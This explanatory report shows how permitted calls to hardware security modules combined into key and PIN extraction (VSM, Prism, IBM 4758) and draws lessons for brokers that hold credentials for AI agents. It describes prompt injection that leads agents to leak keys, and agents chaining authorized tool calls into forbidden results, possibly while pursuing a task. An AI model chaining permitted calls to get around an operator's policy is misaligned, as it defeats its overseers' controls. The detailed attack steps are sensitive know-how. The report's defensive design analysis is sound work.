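# Permitted calls, forbidden results: what attacks on hardware security modules imply for AI agents that act through brokers

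## The question and the basic ideas

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by calling other software, for example to read mail, edit files, query databases or place orders. Most of the services they call require a credential, such as a password, key or token. The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, can give the agent the credential or use a broker. A broker is a program that keeps credentials or permissions to itself and carries out a fixed set of calls on the agent's behalf. Through a broker, the agent can make only the calls that the operator has approved. The question is whether those calls can still together produce a result that the operator has forbidden.

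The question is older than AI agents. Banks have long kept their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, devices that use a key on request without revealing it. Around 2000, researchers began to show that certain sequences of permitted commands made these devices reveal the secrets they were meant to protect. Much of what those researchers learned about finding and excluding such sequences is relevant to brokers, although a language model is a different kind of caller from a dishonest bank programmer.

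### Why operators use brokers

Jin, Guo and Cheung point out in *CapSeal* (2026) that an agent that holds a key can reveal it as well as use it. Many services accept a key from anyone who presents it, so a thief needs to see it only once. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, which may contain a prompt injection, meaning text that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. A web page can steal a key this way by getting the agent to print it. In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, an account of building a broker at the company TRM Labs, Bhinder (2026) argues that isolating an agent and screening its traffic are useless once the agent can read a key.

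Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design change made for this reason. In the earlier version, code written by the company's model, Claude, ran in the same container (a sealed-off environment for running programs) as the credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy fetches the credential that belongs to the session and makes the call. Anthropic did not want to rely on the easier remedy of giving Claude a token with narrow permissions, because such a token protects only as long as Claude cannot work out how to do harm with it, and Claude keeps getting smarter.

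In *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, an individual proposal with no standing as an internet standard, Hartman (2026) describes three ways to build a broker. The broker can forward every request and add the real credential on the way. It can use the real credential to issue a short-lived, narrowly scoped token, which the agent then presents directly to the service. Or it can give the agent the real key and schedule its cancellation, which Hartman advises against except for old services that allow nothing better. Hartman recommends the short-lived token as the main design because forwarding every request adds delay and creates a single point of failure. However, only the forwarding design keeps every working credential from the agent.

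Hartman's motivating case is the theft of March 2026, when attackers planted a credential stealer in packages of LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to hold their keys for many AI providers. Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities. The case also illustrates a risk of using brokers, because a gateway that holds many keys is much like a broker. Hartman rates compromise of the broker as the only critical threat in the design.

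Brokers are still far from universal. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc, and in November *Agent Authenticator* (2026) described the usual credential as exportable and broadly scoped. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents in which a small companion program beside each agent acts as the broker and holds the keys. An attacker who takes over the agent does not get the keys, but can make any call the companion program's interface allows, in any order and as often as its limits permit.

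### Hardware security modules and security APIs

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005) trace the civilian line in *Cryptographic processors* back to the IBM 3848, a steel cabinet attached to a mainframe, with switches that wiped the keys when someone opened it. The main worry was the bank's own staff. Bond and Anderson (2001) explain in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* that access controls on an ordinary computer would have left many programmers and operators able to get at the keys. Those people needed the results of the cryptography to do their jobs, but not the keys. An agent behind a broker is in much the same position.

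The set of commands through which an untrusted program uses such a device is its security API. (An API, or application programming interface, is any set of calls that one program offers to another.) Steel explains in *Analysis of Security APIs FAQ* that a security API is designed to enforce a policy whatever commands the caller sends, in whatever order and with whatever parameters. An ordinary cryptographic API encrypts whatever the caller asks it to, and the caller must decide whether that is wise. Anderson and colleagues write that the designer of a security API usually assumes an opponent controls the computer that sends the commands. Their definition requires cryptography, but Steel's is broader and includes the interface to Google Maps. Under Steel's definition, a broker has a security API if its operator relies on it to prevent something.

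A few cryptographic terms recur in the published cases, and toy numbers are enough to show what they mean.

*Encryption* scrambles a message with a key so that only someone who has the key can read it. Suppose the rule is to add the key to every digit and drop the tens. With the key 3, the message 4912 becomes 7245, and subtracting 3 from each digit recovers the message. Real ciphers are far harder to undo without the key.

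Early devices had too little protected memory for all the keys a bank used, so they kept only a few *master keys* inside, and the host computer stored the other keys, called working keys, in encrypted form. With a master key of 5, the host would store the working key 8214 as 3769. The host sends 3769 along with each command, and the device recovers 8214 internally. The IBM 3848 had three master keys, and the one used to encrypt a working key also determined what that key could do. One allowed unrestricted encryption and decryption, while the others limited a key to "local" or "remote" use.

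A *handle* is a reference to a key inside a device, which lets a program use the key without knowing its value. For example, a program might ask the device to sign an invoice with key number 17, and nobody can work out the key from the number. Jin and colleagues apply the idea to agents, with a broker that issues a handle standing for one narrow kind of action, such as sending a request in a fixed form to a single web address.

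*Key wrapping* means encrypting one key under another so that a program can store it or move it outside the device. To copy its payroll key, 6042, to a second office, a firm could wrap it under a transport key, 7, that the devices in both offices hold. The firm sends the wrapped key, 3719, and the receiving device unwraps it to recover 6042.

An *attribute* is a flag on a key that permits or forbids a use, such as wrapping or decrypting. If the payroll key carries "decrypt: yes" and "wrap: no", the device will refuse to use it to wrap another key. However, Adão, Focardi and Luccio observe in *Type-Based Analysis of Generic Key Management APIs* that the declarations of intended use in real APIs are too weak to keep keys secure.

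*Exclusive-or*, written ⊕, compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, so 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110. Combining the result with 1010 again gives back 1100, and combining any string with itself gives all zeros. Banks used exclusive-or to split a key between people. If one engineer carries 1100 and a colleague carries 1010, the receiving machine combines these shares into the key, 0110, which neither person knows.

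### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A teacher will tell any pupil the class average on a test, but not another pupil's mark. Four pupils sit the test and average 12. A fifth sits it a day late, and the average rises to 13. A pupil who asked for the average on both days can work out that the first four marks total 48 and all five total 65, so the latecomer got 17. Each answer was harmless on its own, but the two together revealed a mark the teacher meant to keep private.

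A *policy* states which outcomes must never occur. In this story, the policy is that no pupil learns another's mark. A *trace* is one finite sequence of calls with their arguments and results; here it consists of two questions and two answers. A *composite violation* is a sequence of calls that are each permitted but whose results together break the policy. A *per-call check* is a guard that approves or refuses each call by looking at that call alone. It cannot help the teacher here, because the second day's question is identical to the first day's. To protect the mark, the teacher must either remember earlier answers or stop giving averages.

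*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) states the idea formally for AI agents. Each action *a* has a guard, a condition on the current state of the system. A trace *t* = *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ is locally authorized if every action's guard holds when the agent takes that action. A separate global policy Φ describes what the user authorized for the task as a whole. The failure is a locally authorized trace that violates Φ. The paper also counts as failures pairs of traces that look innocent separately and violate the policy only when compared, such as two runs of a scheduling assistant that offers different free slots depending on why a busy slot is busy.

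*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines a tool-using agent's trace as the user's messages, the agent's messages, and the tool calls and their results, excluding the model's internal reasoning. It also separates policies that can be checked from the current call alone from policies that depend on history. "Never send mail outside the company" can be checked from the current call, while "Pay only an account that appeared earlier in a trusted record" also requires checking earlier parts of the trace.

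*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example. An agent preparing a summary for executives reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each of the four calls, but together they send out confidential salary data, and this can happen without an attack. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a different harm, in an underwriting process where several components each remove one exception from a case, as each is permitted to do, until the case no longer goes to the person whose approval the rules require. The field has not settled on a name for this pattern. Pandey and colleagues call it "compositional authorization failure", and Jiang and colleagues call it "permission laundering".

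In a composite violation, every command does exactly what the manual promises. The flaw is in the design, so even a perfect reimplementation would have it. With a coding bug, a command departs from its specification, and a programmer can fix it by making the two agree. Bond and Anderson complained in 2001 that research had mostly gone into avoiding implementation errors and checking code against its specification, and that hardly anyone was checking the design of the API.

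Theft of a password is different again. A thief holds the credential and can use it from anywhere, which is the danger a broker removes. Someone who exploits a composite violation steals no credential to get in and makes only calls that the system accepts, and the log shows an authorized caller doing authorized things. (Nor is it quite the same as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority, since a single misdirected call can be enough for that.)

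The damage comes in two forms. In *key extraction*, someone learns the value of a secret key and can use it outside the device, unlogged, until the owner replaces it. In a *policy bypass without extraction*, the caller gets the device to use the key for a forbidden purpose without revealing it. For example, a broker might sign any payment up to 1,000 euros, under a policy that no supplier receives more than 5,000 a day. Ten payments of 900 euros to one supplier in a day would break the policy without the signing key leaving the broker. Cutting off the caller's access stops further abuse but doesn't recover the money. Anderson and colleagues recognized this problem in HSMs. If a hacked server can call any function it likes, the owner still has custody of the keys but no longer controls them. A promise that the agent never sees a credential therefore covers extraction but not bypass.

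### Existence, discovery and use

Three things need separate evidence: whether such sequences exist in a given API, whether anyone can find them, and whether an AI agent would find or use them.

One working trace proves that a composite violation exists, but proving that none exists takes an argument that covers every possible trace. In 2000 Anderson asked how a designer could be sure there was not "some chain of 17 transactions which will leak a clear key". An HSM with 50 commands, a modest number, allows about 7.6 × 10²⁸ sequences of that length, without counting the different arguments each command can take.

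A flaw can also exist for years without anyone finding it. People found some of the early flaws by reading manuals closely and others by using programs such as model checkers. A model checker explores every reachable state of a formal model and returns a trace if it can reach a forbidden one. If it finds none, that result holds only for the model, and someone still has to show that the real device behaves the same way.

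Evidence about agents has to cover both deliberate search and accident. An agent might look for a forbidden sequence because an attacker directs it to, or because the sequence is a way to finish its task. It might also produce one by accident during routine work, as in the salary example. An agent's skill at searching is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. But that skill matters to the broker's designer, because a short list of permitted calls may stop only callers that cannot plan 17 steps ahead. Anthropic was wary of narrow tokens for the same reason.

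## Bank security modules and the first composite attacks

The first published composite violations took far fewer than 17 steps. Two or three ordinary commands were enough to extract customers' PINs from the Visa Security Module (VSM), one of the most widely used bank security modules from the mid-1980s on.

### What the Visa Security Module protected

Visa wanted its member banks to connect their cash machines so that a customer of one bank could withdraw money at another. A PIN typed at another bank's machine then had to pass through the computers of a bank the customer had never dealt with. Bond and Anderson describe two ways this could cost a bank money. A programmer who saw PINs could forge cards, and a customer who had withdrawn cash could deny it and blame such a programmer. The policy was therefore that no single employee of any bank in the network should learn any customer's PIN.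 To enforce it, banks split the most sensitive jobs between people who would have to collude to cheat.

The bank computed each PIN from the account number. In an example from Anderson's *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, the module encrypts account number 8807012345691715 with a secret PIN key, and the result begins A2CE. A fixed table turns the letters into digits, which gives 0224. The bank then adds an offset, 6565, digit by digit to get the customer's PIN, 6789. The offset is on the card and isn't secret, so anyone who has the PIN key can work out the PIN for any card.

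By 2000 the VSM had about 60 commands. Any program on the bank's mainframe could use the everyday ones, such as those that check a PIN or re-encrypt it for the next bank. *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets (Discussion)* (Anderson, 2001) says the designers meant only one or two combinations of commands to produce an unencrypted PIN, and all of those required a supervisor's password or the turn of a metal key.

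Anderson knew from experience that an extra command could upset such a plan. One bank using a security module he had designed was moving its customers to longer account numbers. That would have changed their PINs, so the bank asked for a command that took an old and a new account number and returned the difference between the two PINs. Anderson supplied it and warned the bank to remove it after the one batch job, but the bank left it in. About a year and a half later, one of the bank's programmers realized that any programmer there could work out the managing director's PIN by entering the director's account number and their own. The programmer reported this to the boss.

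One bad command was enough in that case, and a careful reviewer could have caught it by reading its description. Anderson worried more about harm that no single command's description would reveal. The VSM's original designer told Anderson and colleagues that the device was secure when it was sold to Visa, and that commands added since then had made it insecure. The designer had an interest in believing this, but the offset command makes it plausible.

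### A key share combined with itself

When a bank installed a cash machine, the machine and the bank's VSM needed a common key, called the terminal master key. Two people each carried one share of the key to the machine and typed that share in, and the machine combined the shares with exclusive-or. The VSM had to arrive at the same key without any programmer learning it.

It did this with two commands. Write {X}K for X encrypted under the key K, and KM for one of the module's master keys. Each time a program called "Generate Key Share", the module printed a new share on its own printer, for one of the couriers, and returned an encrypted copy to the program. After two calls the program held {A}KM and {B}KM. It then sent both to "Combine Key Share":

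{A}KM, {B}KM → {A ⊕ B}KM

The programmer saw only encrypted values.

Shortly after a talk on the subject in April 2000, Anderson noticed that a programmer could send the same encrypted share twice:

{A}KM, {A}KM → {A ⊕ A}KM = {0}KM

The two copies cancel out, so the module would return a terminal master key of all zeros, properly encrypted and ready for use, even if the programmer did not know A.

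Because telephone lines were unreliable, a third command let the VSM encrypt the PIN key under a terminal master key and send it to a cash machine, which could then check PINs while the network was down. If the programmer named the zero key as the terminal master key, the module returned the PIN key encrypted under a key of all zeros. The programmer could decrypt that on any computer and then calculate any customer's PIN.

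The programmer could also use the zero key in other ways. In Anderson's first, slower version of the attack, the programmer encrypted every possible PIN under the zero key and submitted them one by one to the command that checks PINs, which took about 5,000 tries on average. Anderson then found a translation command that would re-encrypt almost every interesting key in the device under the zero key. Removing any one of the commands that used the zero key would have left the others, so the place to stop the attack was the step that created a known key.

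"Combine Key Share" makes sense on its own if its two inputs are separate secret shares. The designers assumed they would be, because the bank's procedure called for two shares and two couriers, but the module did not check. Checking that the inputs differed would have blocked this particular sequence. Bond and Anderson argue more broadly that whenever a designer combines keys with a function that has arithmetic properties, such as exclusive-or, someone has to check how those properties affect every command that uses the result.

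They also compare the VSM with military systems that keep secret information from flowing down to people without clearance. A terminal master key that can encrypt the PIN key has to be as secret as the PIN key. But the programmer in this attack did damage without learning any existing secret key, by putting a known value in a place meant for secret ones. Rules that only stop secrets from flowing out don't cover that. *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* (Bond, 2001) begins its list of design advice with a rule that does, which is to keep known or chosen keys out of the key hierarchy.

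### Two kinds of key with one type

The VSM sorted keys into nine types and restricted each type to certain commands. Nine types were too few for the module's work. Terminal master keys, which protect other keys on their way to a cash machine, had the same type as PIN keys, which turn account numbers into PINs.

The module also handled communications keys, which the bank and a cash machine used to authenticate their messages to each other. The messages were not secret, so the designers saw little harm in letting a programmer choose such a key. One command took any unencrypted value and returned it encrypted as a communications key. Another took an encrypted communications key and re-encrypted it under a terminal master key, so the bank could send it to a cash machine.

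Suppose a programmer enters a customer's account number as if it were a communications key. The programmer then calls the command that prepares a key for a cash machine, but supplies the PIN key in place of a terminal master key. The module accepts the PIN key because it has the type the command expects. It then encrypts the account number under the PIN key, which is how the bank produces a PIN, and returns the result to the programmer.

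In the earlier toy cipher of digit-by-digit addition, a PIN key of 3 gives account 4912 the PIN 7245. The master key for communications keys is 6. The master key for terminal master keys and PIN keys is 5, so the host stores the PIN key as 8. The programmer enters 4912 as a communications key and gets back 0578, then sends 0578 and 8 to the command that prepares keys for cash machines. The module recovers 4912 and 3, encrypts 4912 under 3, and returns 7245, the account's PIN.

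Each command is reasonable when used as intended. A programmer who chooses a communications key gains little, and a key encrypted for a cash machine is of no use to anyone who lacks the terminal master key. The mistake was to assume that an encrypted value is always safe to hand out. In this attack the encrypted value is itself the secret, so the attacker does not need to decrypt it. Bond suggests that the flaw is hard to spot because people who analyze such a system do not expect encrypted output to be sensitive.

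The VSM also had a command that did the same calculation on purpose, to print a customer's PIN. Anderson and colleagues show that this command sent its output to the secure printer, while the command for cash machines sent its output to the host. A separate type for PIN keys would have stopped the sequence. The sequence had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, as had the trick with the repeated share.

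### Letting a program look for the sequence

The zero key was found by inspection, but a program found the sequence that outputs a PIN. As Bond and Anderson describe it, the program held a map of how commands turn one type of key or data into another, computed the map's transitive closure, and scanned the resulting combinations for undesirable properties.

A transitive closure adds every indirect connection to a list of direct ones. One VSM command turns a value the programmer chooses into an encrypted communications key. Another takes an encrypted communications key and returns the same value encrypted under a terminal master key, or under a PIN key, because the two kinds of key have the same type. The program therefore adds a direct link from chosen values to values encrypted under a PIN key, and keeps adding links until it finds no new ones.

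This method can handle long sequences of commands. There are only nine types of key, so there are few possible links between them, and once the program has found them all it has covered chains of 17 commands as well as chains of two. But the map records only the types of keys and not their values. It shows that combining two shares of a terminal master key gives a terminal master key, but misses that the result is the zero key when the two shares are the same. Bond and Anderson themselves called their formal methods crude.

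The idea of automating the search was older. *An automatic search for security flaws in key management schemes* (Longley and Rigby, 1992) described a tool that grew out of work in the late 1980s with Eracom, a maker of security modules. Buhle explains in *Das Longley und Rigby-Tool*, a seminar paper from Humboldt University in Berlin, that the tool searched backward from a secret the attacker must never obtain. The designer named that secret and listed what the attacker started with, including all the recorded messages and the use of every command. If the secret was not on the list, the program looked for a command that could produce it, and the inputs to that command became its new goals.

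Suppose the attacker has recorded a message *x* encrypted under the key *k*₂, and *k*₂ encrypted under *k*₁, and also knows *k*₁. To get *x*, the program needs *k*₂, and to get *k*₂ it needs *k*₁, which is on the list. The program then prints the two decryptions in the order an attacker would do them.

Longley and Rigby tried the tool on a key management scheme for a network of shop payment terminals, which they received shortly before it was due to go into use. Each key carried an eight-bit tag indicating its purpose. The forbidden result was to place a key the attacker knew where the network would use it to protect new session keys. The attacker could then read everything that followed.

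The first search failed, but the program listed the items it had been unable to obtain. One was an encrypted key with a particular tag. A person reading the list could see that an attacker could get one by trying random strings of bits, since one in 256 would decrypt to something with the right tag. With that item added to the attacker's starting list, the second search also failed, but the program listed another value that random bits could supply. The third search found a complete attack. The designers had to rework the scheme, and the network never used the original version.

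A person and a program found that flaw together. The survey *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Protocols* (Meadows, 1995) identifies this human help as the main difference between Longley and Rigby's tool and the Interrogator, an earlier program that searched exhaustively. By then the Interrogator had reproduced several known attacks but had not found a new one.

A search that found no attack did not prove that a module was secure. The tool looked only for the results its user had specified, and Buhle notes that there was no proof it would find every attack. Anderson and colleagues add that it used rules of thumb to restrict the search, and they write that finding nothing gives only "a measure of assurance".

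Users of Longley and Rigby's program had to name the forbidden result in advance. For the VSM, that would have meant naming "an account number encrypted under the PIN key", the kind of value Bond thinks people overlook. The closure program listed what a caller could reach without needing a named target, but someone still had to recognize the dangerous item on the list.

### Permitted answers that add up

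Some commands reveal a little information every time they work properly. A command that checks PINs has to answer yes or no, and even a no rules out one possible PIN. Anderson described the leak in 2000 as a fraction of a bit per check. The VSM did not count failed attempts, so the bank needed another system to count them and freeze the account at a set limit, such as three or twelve.

With 10,000 possible PINs, an insider who guesses blindly needs about 5,000 checks on average. Banks could accept that risk because finding one PIN on a 1980s module would take at least ten minutes, and customers would probably report the strange withdrawals before the insider had found many more.

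Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, showed that each yes-or-no answer could reveal far more than the banks supposed. Their attacks use the decimalisation table, which turns letters into digits when the module computes a PIN. Many modules let the calling program supply this table with each check, and nobody treated it as sensitive because the usual table is public. But a caller who alters the table changes the calculation, and therefore what a yes or a no means. The answer can then show, for example, whether a certain digit occurs anywhere in the PIN.

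That question is much more useful than "Is the PIN 4071?", to which the answer is nearly always no. A question is most useful when yes and no are equally likely, because either answer then rules out half of the remaining candidates. Bond and Zieliński used a program that chose each query to get as close to an even split as possible, given the answers so far. It found a four-digit PIN in 15 queries on average, compared with 5,000 for blind guessing, and never needed more than 24.

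Attackers can do little better than this. Thirteen queries that each halve the remaining candidates can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 PINs, so 10,000 equally likely PINs need slightly more than 13 queries on average. Focardi's lecture slides, *Security APIs*, give an average of 14.47 queries for strategies that Focardi and Luccio generated automatically in 2010.

A typical module of 2003 could check about 60 trial PINs a second on top of its normal work. Bond and Zieliński estimated that a dishonest programmer could therefore find about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with 24 by guessing. They tested the method on all 10,000 PINs and then used it to extract PINs from an IBM 4758, a later and more elaborate module. They had only the specification for the VSM, but the attack worked against the specification too.

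A limit on failed attempts helps less than one might expect. Fifteen queries are hard to find among millions of genuine ones. If the alarm goes off after three failures in a row, an insider can spread the queries out between the customer's own correct entries, each of which resets the count.

Where a bank uses the standard table, a per-call check that refuses any other table is enough to stop this attack. Some banks had their own tables and were harder to protect, because one variant of the attack, which averaged 16.5 queries, changed the genuine table only slightly and would have passed a check that the table looked reasonable. Bond and Zieliński therefore recommended protecting the table cryptographically, so that the module would accept only authorized ones. In the long run, they preferred to drop the tables and store random PINs in encrypted form.

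None of this removes the need to count. A fixed table brings the attacker back to 5,000 guesses, but it does not stop the guessing. The bank needs one control on how much a single answer can reveal and another on how many answers a caller can get. (The same is true of an AI agent that may put many small questions to a private database.)

Error messages can leak information in the same way. Anderson and colleagues describe an attack, found by Jolyon Clulow, on a routine test that designers had added to catch accidentally corrupted data, which it did well. After decrypting a PIN, the module reported an error if any digit was not between 0 and 9. The outcome depended partly on the account number, which the caller supplied. By repeating the call with different account numbers and noting which ones caused an error, an insider could narrow a digit of the PIN to two possibilities.

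### The Prism module and its master key

In the VSM, one compromised key could quickly expose many others. A caller could usually choose any key of the right type to protect the module's output. Someone who knew one terminal master key could therefore have the module re-encrypt the others under it.

The Prism security module was better at containing such damage. Bond's January 2002 talk *The Hazards of Security API Design* describes its use in South Africa, where two million customers had prepayment electricity meters. They bought credit from vending machines in local shops as coded numbers, called tokens. A Prism module in each machine protected the vending keys used to generate them, and anyone who learned one of these keys could make unlimited free tokens.

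Prism's designers arranged the keys in a hierarchy, where each key encrypted the ones below it, and tied every key to the register that held its parent. If an attacker learned a parent key, only its direct children were at risk, and other keys of the same type stayed safe. Bond and Anderson thought this was the most successful answer they had seen to the problem, although the module had too few registers for customers to extend the scheme very far.

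The master key at the top had no parent. Three security officers loaded it when a vending machine first went into service. Each typed in a share, and the module combined the shares with exclusive-or. After each entry, the module encrypted a fixed value under the key formed so far and returned check digits from the result. The officer could compare these with the expected digits to see whether the share had been entered correctly.

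This was a sensible way to catch typing errors as long as only the three officers used the command and they stopped when the key was complete. The module enforced neither condition. Anyone with access could keep adding shares of their choice, and the module would return new check digits each time.

Each added share changed the master key by a known amount. In a few hours, an attacker could collect the check digits for about 65,000 variants of the key without knowing the variants themselves. The attacker could then try keys on an ordinary computer until one produced any of the recorded check digits. Because the attacker knew how the matching variant differed from the master key, they could then calculate the master key. Bond compares this to a thief in a car park, who needs to try far fewer keys if any car will do.

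The check digits had a second weakness. The master key consisted of two halves, and the module returned separate digits for each, so an attacker could search for the halves one at a time. Bond and Anderson estimated that this would take about 2³⁹ trials, or 550 billion, compared with about 2⁵⁵ to find a single key the length of one half by brute force. They tried the attack on a real device and recovered its master key. Bond reports that the search took three and a half days on six PCs worth about £4,500 in total.

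The same shortcut worked against eight of the VSM's nine key types, because it set no limit on how many keys a caller could generate. But the VSM loaded shares more safely. When two banks set up a key between them, the VSM produced a check value for the finished key along with the three shares. The receiving module activated the key only if the shares entered there matched that value, so nobody could keep adding shares and watch how the digits changed.

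## The IBM 4758 and its financial command set

The IBM 4758 was a generation newer than the Visa Security Module, with much better physical protection and a far more detailed system of key types. Even so, two Cambridge researchers extracted its keys in 2001 using commands it permitted.

### The device and its commands

The 4758 was a card that fitted inside a PC and cost about $4,000. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of University of Cambridge web pages that Richard Clayton and Mike Bond published in November 2001, describes its defences. Cutting into the case would probably break one of four overlapping conducting patterns, and the card would then erase its keys. The card also erased its keys if its temperature fell, because very cold memory chips keep their contents for minutes without power. It had a sensor to detect X-rays, and shielding to stop stray electrical signals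 from revealing its calculations. It was the first device of its kind to reach Level 4, the top grade of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for tamper resistance. Clayton and Bond knew of no physical attack on it.

The Level 4 rating, the highest, covered the hardware and firmware, and the operating system had a Level 3 rating. But according to the University of Cambridge pages, nobody had validated IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the software that came free with the card and provided the commands banks used.

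The CCA had about 150 commands because, as Bond and Anderson explain, it had to support a wide range of banking work, stay compatible with the old IBM 3848 and do much of what the Visa Security Module did. They quote the computer scientist Roger Needham, who called this "the inevitable evolution of the Swiss army knife". With 150 commands, about 10³⁷ different 17-command sequences can be formed, roughly 130 million times as many as with 50. Banks used access controls to give each employee only some of the commands, so that the most sensitive jobs required at least two people.

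### Control vectors

The Visa module had only nine key types, and one of its flaws arose because two kinds of key shared a type. Matyas (1991), in *Key Processing with Control Vectors*, described a more flexible method that IBM used in the CCA. Every key has a control vector, a string of bits that defines its permitted uses, and the device ties the two together when it encrypts the key. To store a key K of type T, the 4758 combines T with its master key, KM, by exclusive-or and encrypts K under the result:

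K, T → {K}KM⊕T

The host computer sends the control vector along with the encrypted key whenever a program needs it. The control vectors are public.

Suppose the master key is 1100, the control vector for PIN keys is 0001 and the one for data keys is 0010. The device stores a PIN key encrypted under 1100 ⊕ 0001 = 1101. If a programmer presents that PIN key as a data key, the device decrypts it with 1100 ⊕ 0010 = 1110 and gets a meaningless value, so the mislabeled key is useless. One master key can support thousands of key types this way.

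Four key types matter here. Data keys encrypt and decrypt whatever the caller supplies, and PIN keys compute and check PINs. Importer keys protect other keys on their way into a device, and exporter keys protect them on their way out. Keeping PIN keys separate from data keys was especially important, because if a PIN key could pass as a data key, the ordinary encryption command would turn any account number into a PIN.

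### Changing a key's type during import

A key sent from one 4758 to another is encrypted under a transport key combined with the control vector. The caller tells the receiving device what type of key to expect. The device combines that type with its own copy of the transport key, decrypts the incoming key with the result and stores it under the declared type. Several officers enter the transport key as shares, which the device combines by exclusive-or.

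Bond noticed that an officer who altered one share could later change the types of other keys. For example, a transport key of 0110 might be made from the shares 1100 and 1010. A PIN key arrives encrypted under 0110 ⊕ 0001 = 0111. If the second officer typed 1001 instead of 1010, the device holds 0101 as its transport key. The officer then declares the PIN key to be a data key. The device computes 0101 ⊕ 0010 = 0111, so it decrypts the PIN key correctly and stores it as a data key. The officer doesn't need to know the transport key or the PIN key, only the difference between the two public control vectors, 0001 and 0010.

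Banks could use the same adjustment legitimately to import keys from other systems. It was a problem because one person could make it alone. Splitting the transport key prevented any one officer from learning it, but each officer could still alter it.

In reply to a draft of Bond and Anderson's paper, IBM first suggested testing transport keys for errors on import. Bond and Anderson doubted that this would work. If the last officer to enter a share also runs the test, that officer can approve an altered key. If the people who use the key have to test it, any one of them can collude with any one officer, so involving more people makes a dishonest pair more likely. The last officer could also make two versions of the key, submit the true one for testing and keep the altered one for later. They concluded that the device itself has to withhold the key until it passes the test, as the Visa module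 did, or at least mark it as unverified until then.

### Triple-DES keys with separable halves

The DES cipher has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, few enough by 2001 for a well-organized attacker to try them all. Designers of security modules had therefore added triple DES, which commonly uses a key in two halves. The device encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right half and encrypts again with the left. Trying every pair of halves would take 2¹¹² attempts, far too many to be feasible.

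The CCA labelled each half of a key as left or right but did not record which left half belonged with which right half, so a caller could combine halves from different keys. Someone who knew half of one key could pair it with an unknown half of another and search for the unknown half alone. Two searches of at most 2⁵⁶ attempts each could then replace a single search of up to 2¹¹² attempts.

The attacker still needed a known half first, and could get one through a feature meant for backward compatibility. When the two halves of a triple-DES key are the same, two of the three operations cancel out and the result is ordinary DES. This lets a new device communicate with an old one, so the CCA would generate such keys, called replicate keys, on request. A replicate key is only as hard to find as a single DES key, and a caller could make the search easier by generating thousands of them and searching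 for all of them at once, as in the attack on the Prism module.

After finding two replicate keys, an attacker could swap their halves to make a triple-DES key with two different halves, both known. If the new key was an exporter key, the attacker could have the device export other keys encrypted under it and decrypt them elsewhere. The CCA's type system allowed for a distinction between replicate keys and other triple-DES keys, but according to the manual, IBM had not implemented it.

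### The Cambridge demonstration

*Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond turned these weaknesses into a working attack on a 4758 in a simulated bank. Bond's original outline was impractical. It needed three separate sessions at the device, because each session after the first depended on the result of a key search. Each of these searches would have taken from a week to a month, giving a bank's auditors time to notice.

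They got around this by using keys that differed by known amounts. The device created an unknown key share, and they combined it with each number from 0 to 16,383. Finding any one of the resulting keys would reveal the others, so they could use one immediately and work out its value later. This reduced the time at the device to a single session of 10 to 20 minutes.

An ordinary PC would have needed about 20 days to find a key. Clayton and Bond instead programmed a $995 development board to test 33 million keys a second. Even at that speed, trying every DES key would take 69 years, but finding any one of 16,384 keys takes about 25 hours with average luck. The attack required two such searches, which took 27 hours in total when Clayton and Bond ran it at the end of August 2001 and 32 hours when they repeated it in October.

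The attacker had to be an insider with permission to combine key parts, and by the Cambridge pages' estimate, three or four people in a bank would have this access. The insider also needed permission to export keys, encrypt data and generate replicate keys, but did not need an accomplice. Finextra's *Students crack bank security systems* quoted Clayton as saying that a crooked manager could start on a Monday and be off to Bermuda by Wednesday afternoon. The attack yielded every key the device had marked as exportable, and a single stolen PIN key could expose tens of thousands of accounts.

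Building the attack also revealed flaws that theoretical analysis had missed. Clayton and Bond found that they could turn a replicate key into an ordinary triple-DES key by adding a share with two different halves. IBM then studied the attack and found a coding error that made part of it unnecessary. The specification barred the CCA from exporting a full triple-DES key under a replicate key, but the code allowed it, so nobody could have found the error by analysing the specification alone.

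IBM had known about this type of attack for almost a year when Clayton and Bond made their work public on 8 November 2001. IBM's statement, quoted on the University of Cambridge pages, called the attack "infeasible in realistic system implementations" because it required a trusted insider who could run chosen programs and copy information from the system. Protection from insiders was a main reason to buy such a device, though a well-run bank might have prevented those actions itself, and the CCA's designers had intended that no one person could extract its keys.

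The British banks' trade body, APACS, replied that the 4758 was no longer in use and that banks now chose PINs at random. Random PINs remove the danger from a stolen PIN key, but they don't protect the other keys in the device, such as those that encrypt PINs or messages to cash machines.

IBM advised customers to disable the command for entering key parts and to use public-key methods instead. On 5 February 2002 it released version 2.41 of the CCA, which separated adding key parts from testing and completing a key, so the person who completed the key could no longer change it. It also blocked the tricks with replicate keys. The University of Cambridge pages called the new version "a much safer product", but noted that it included switches to turn the fixes off, for customers who were upgrading for other reasons. IBM's Todd Arnold (2002) wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that there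 had been no reported attacks on a 4758 by this method.

### What automated analysis found

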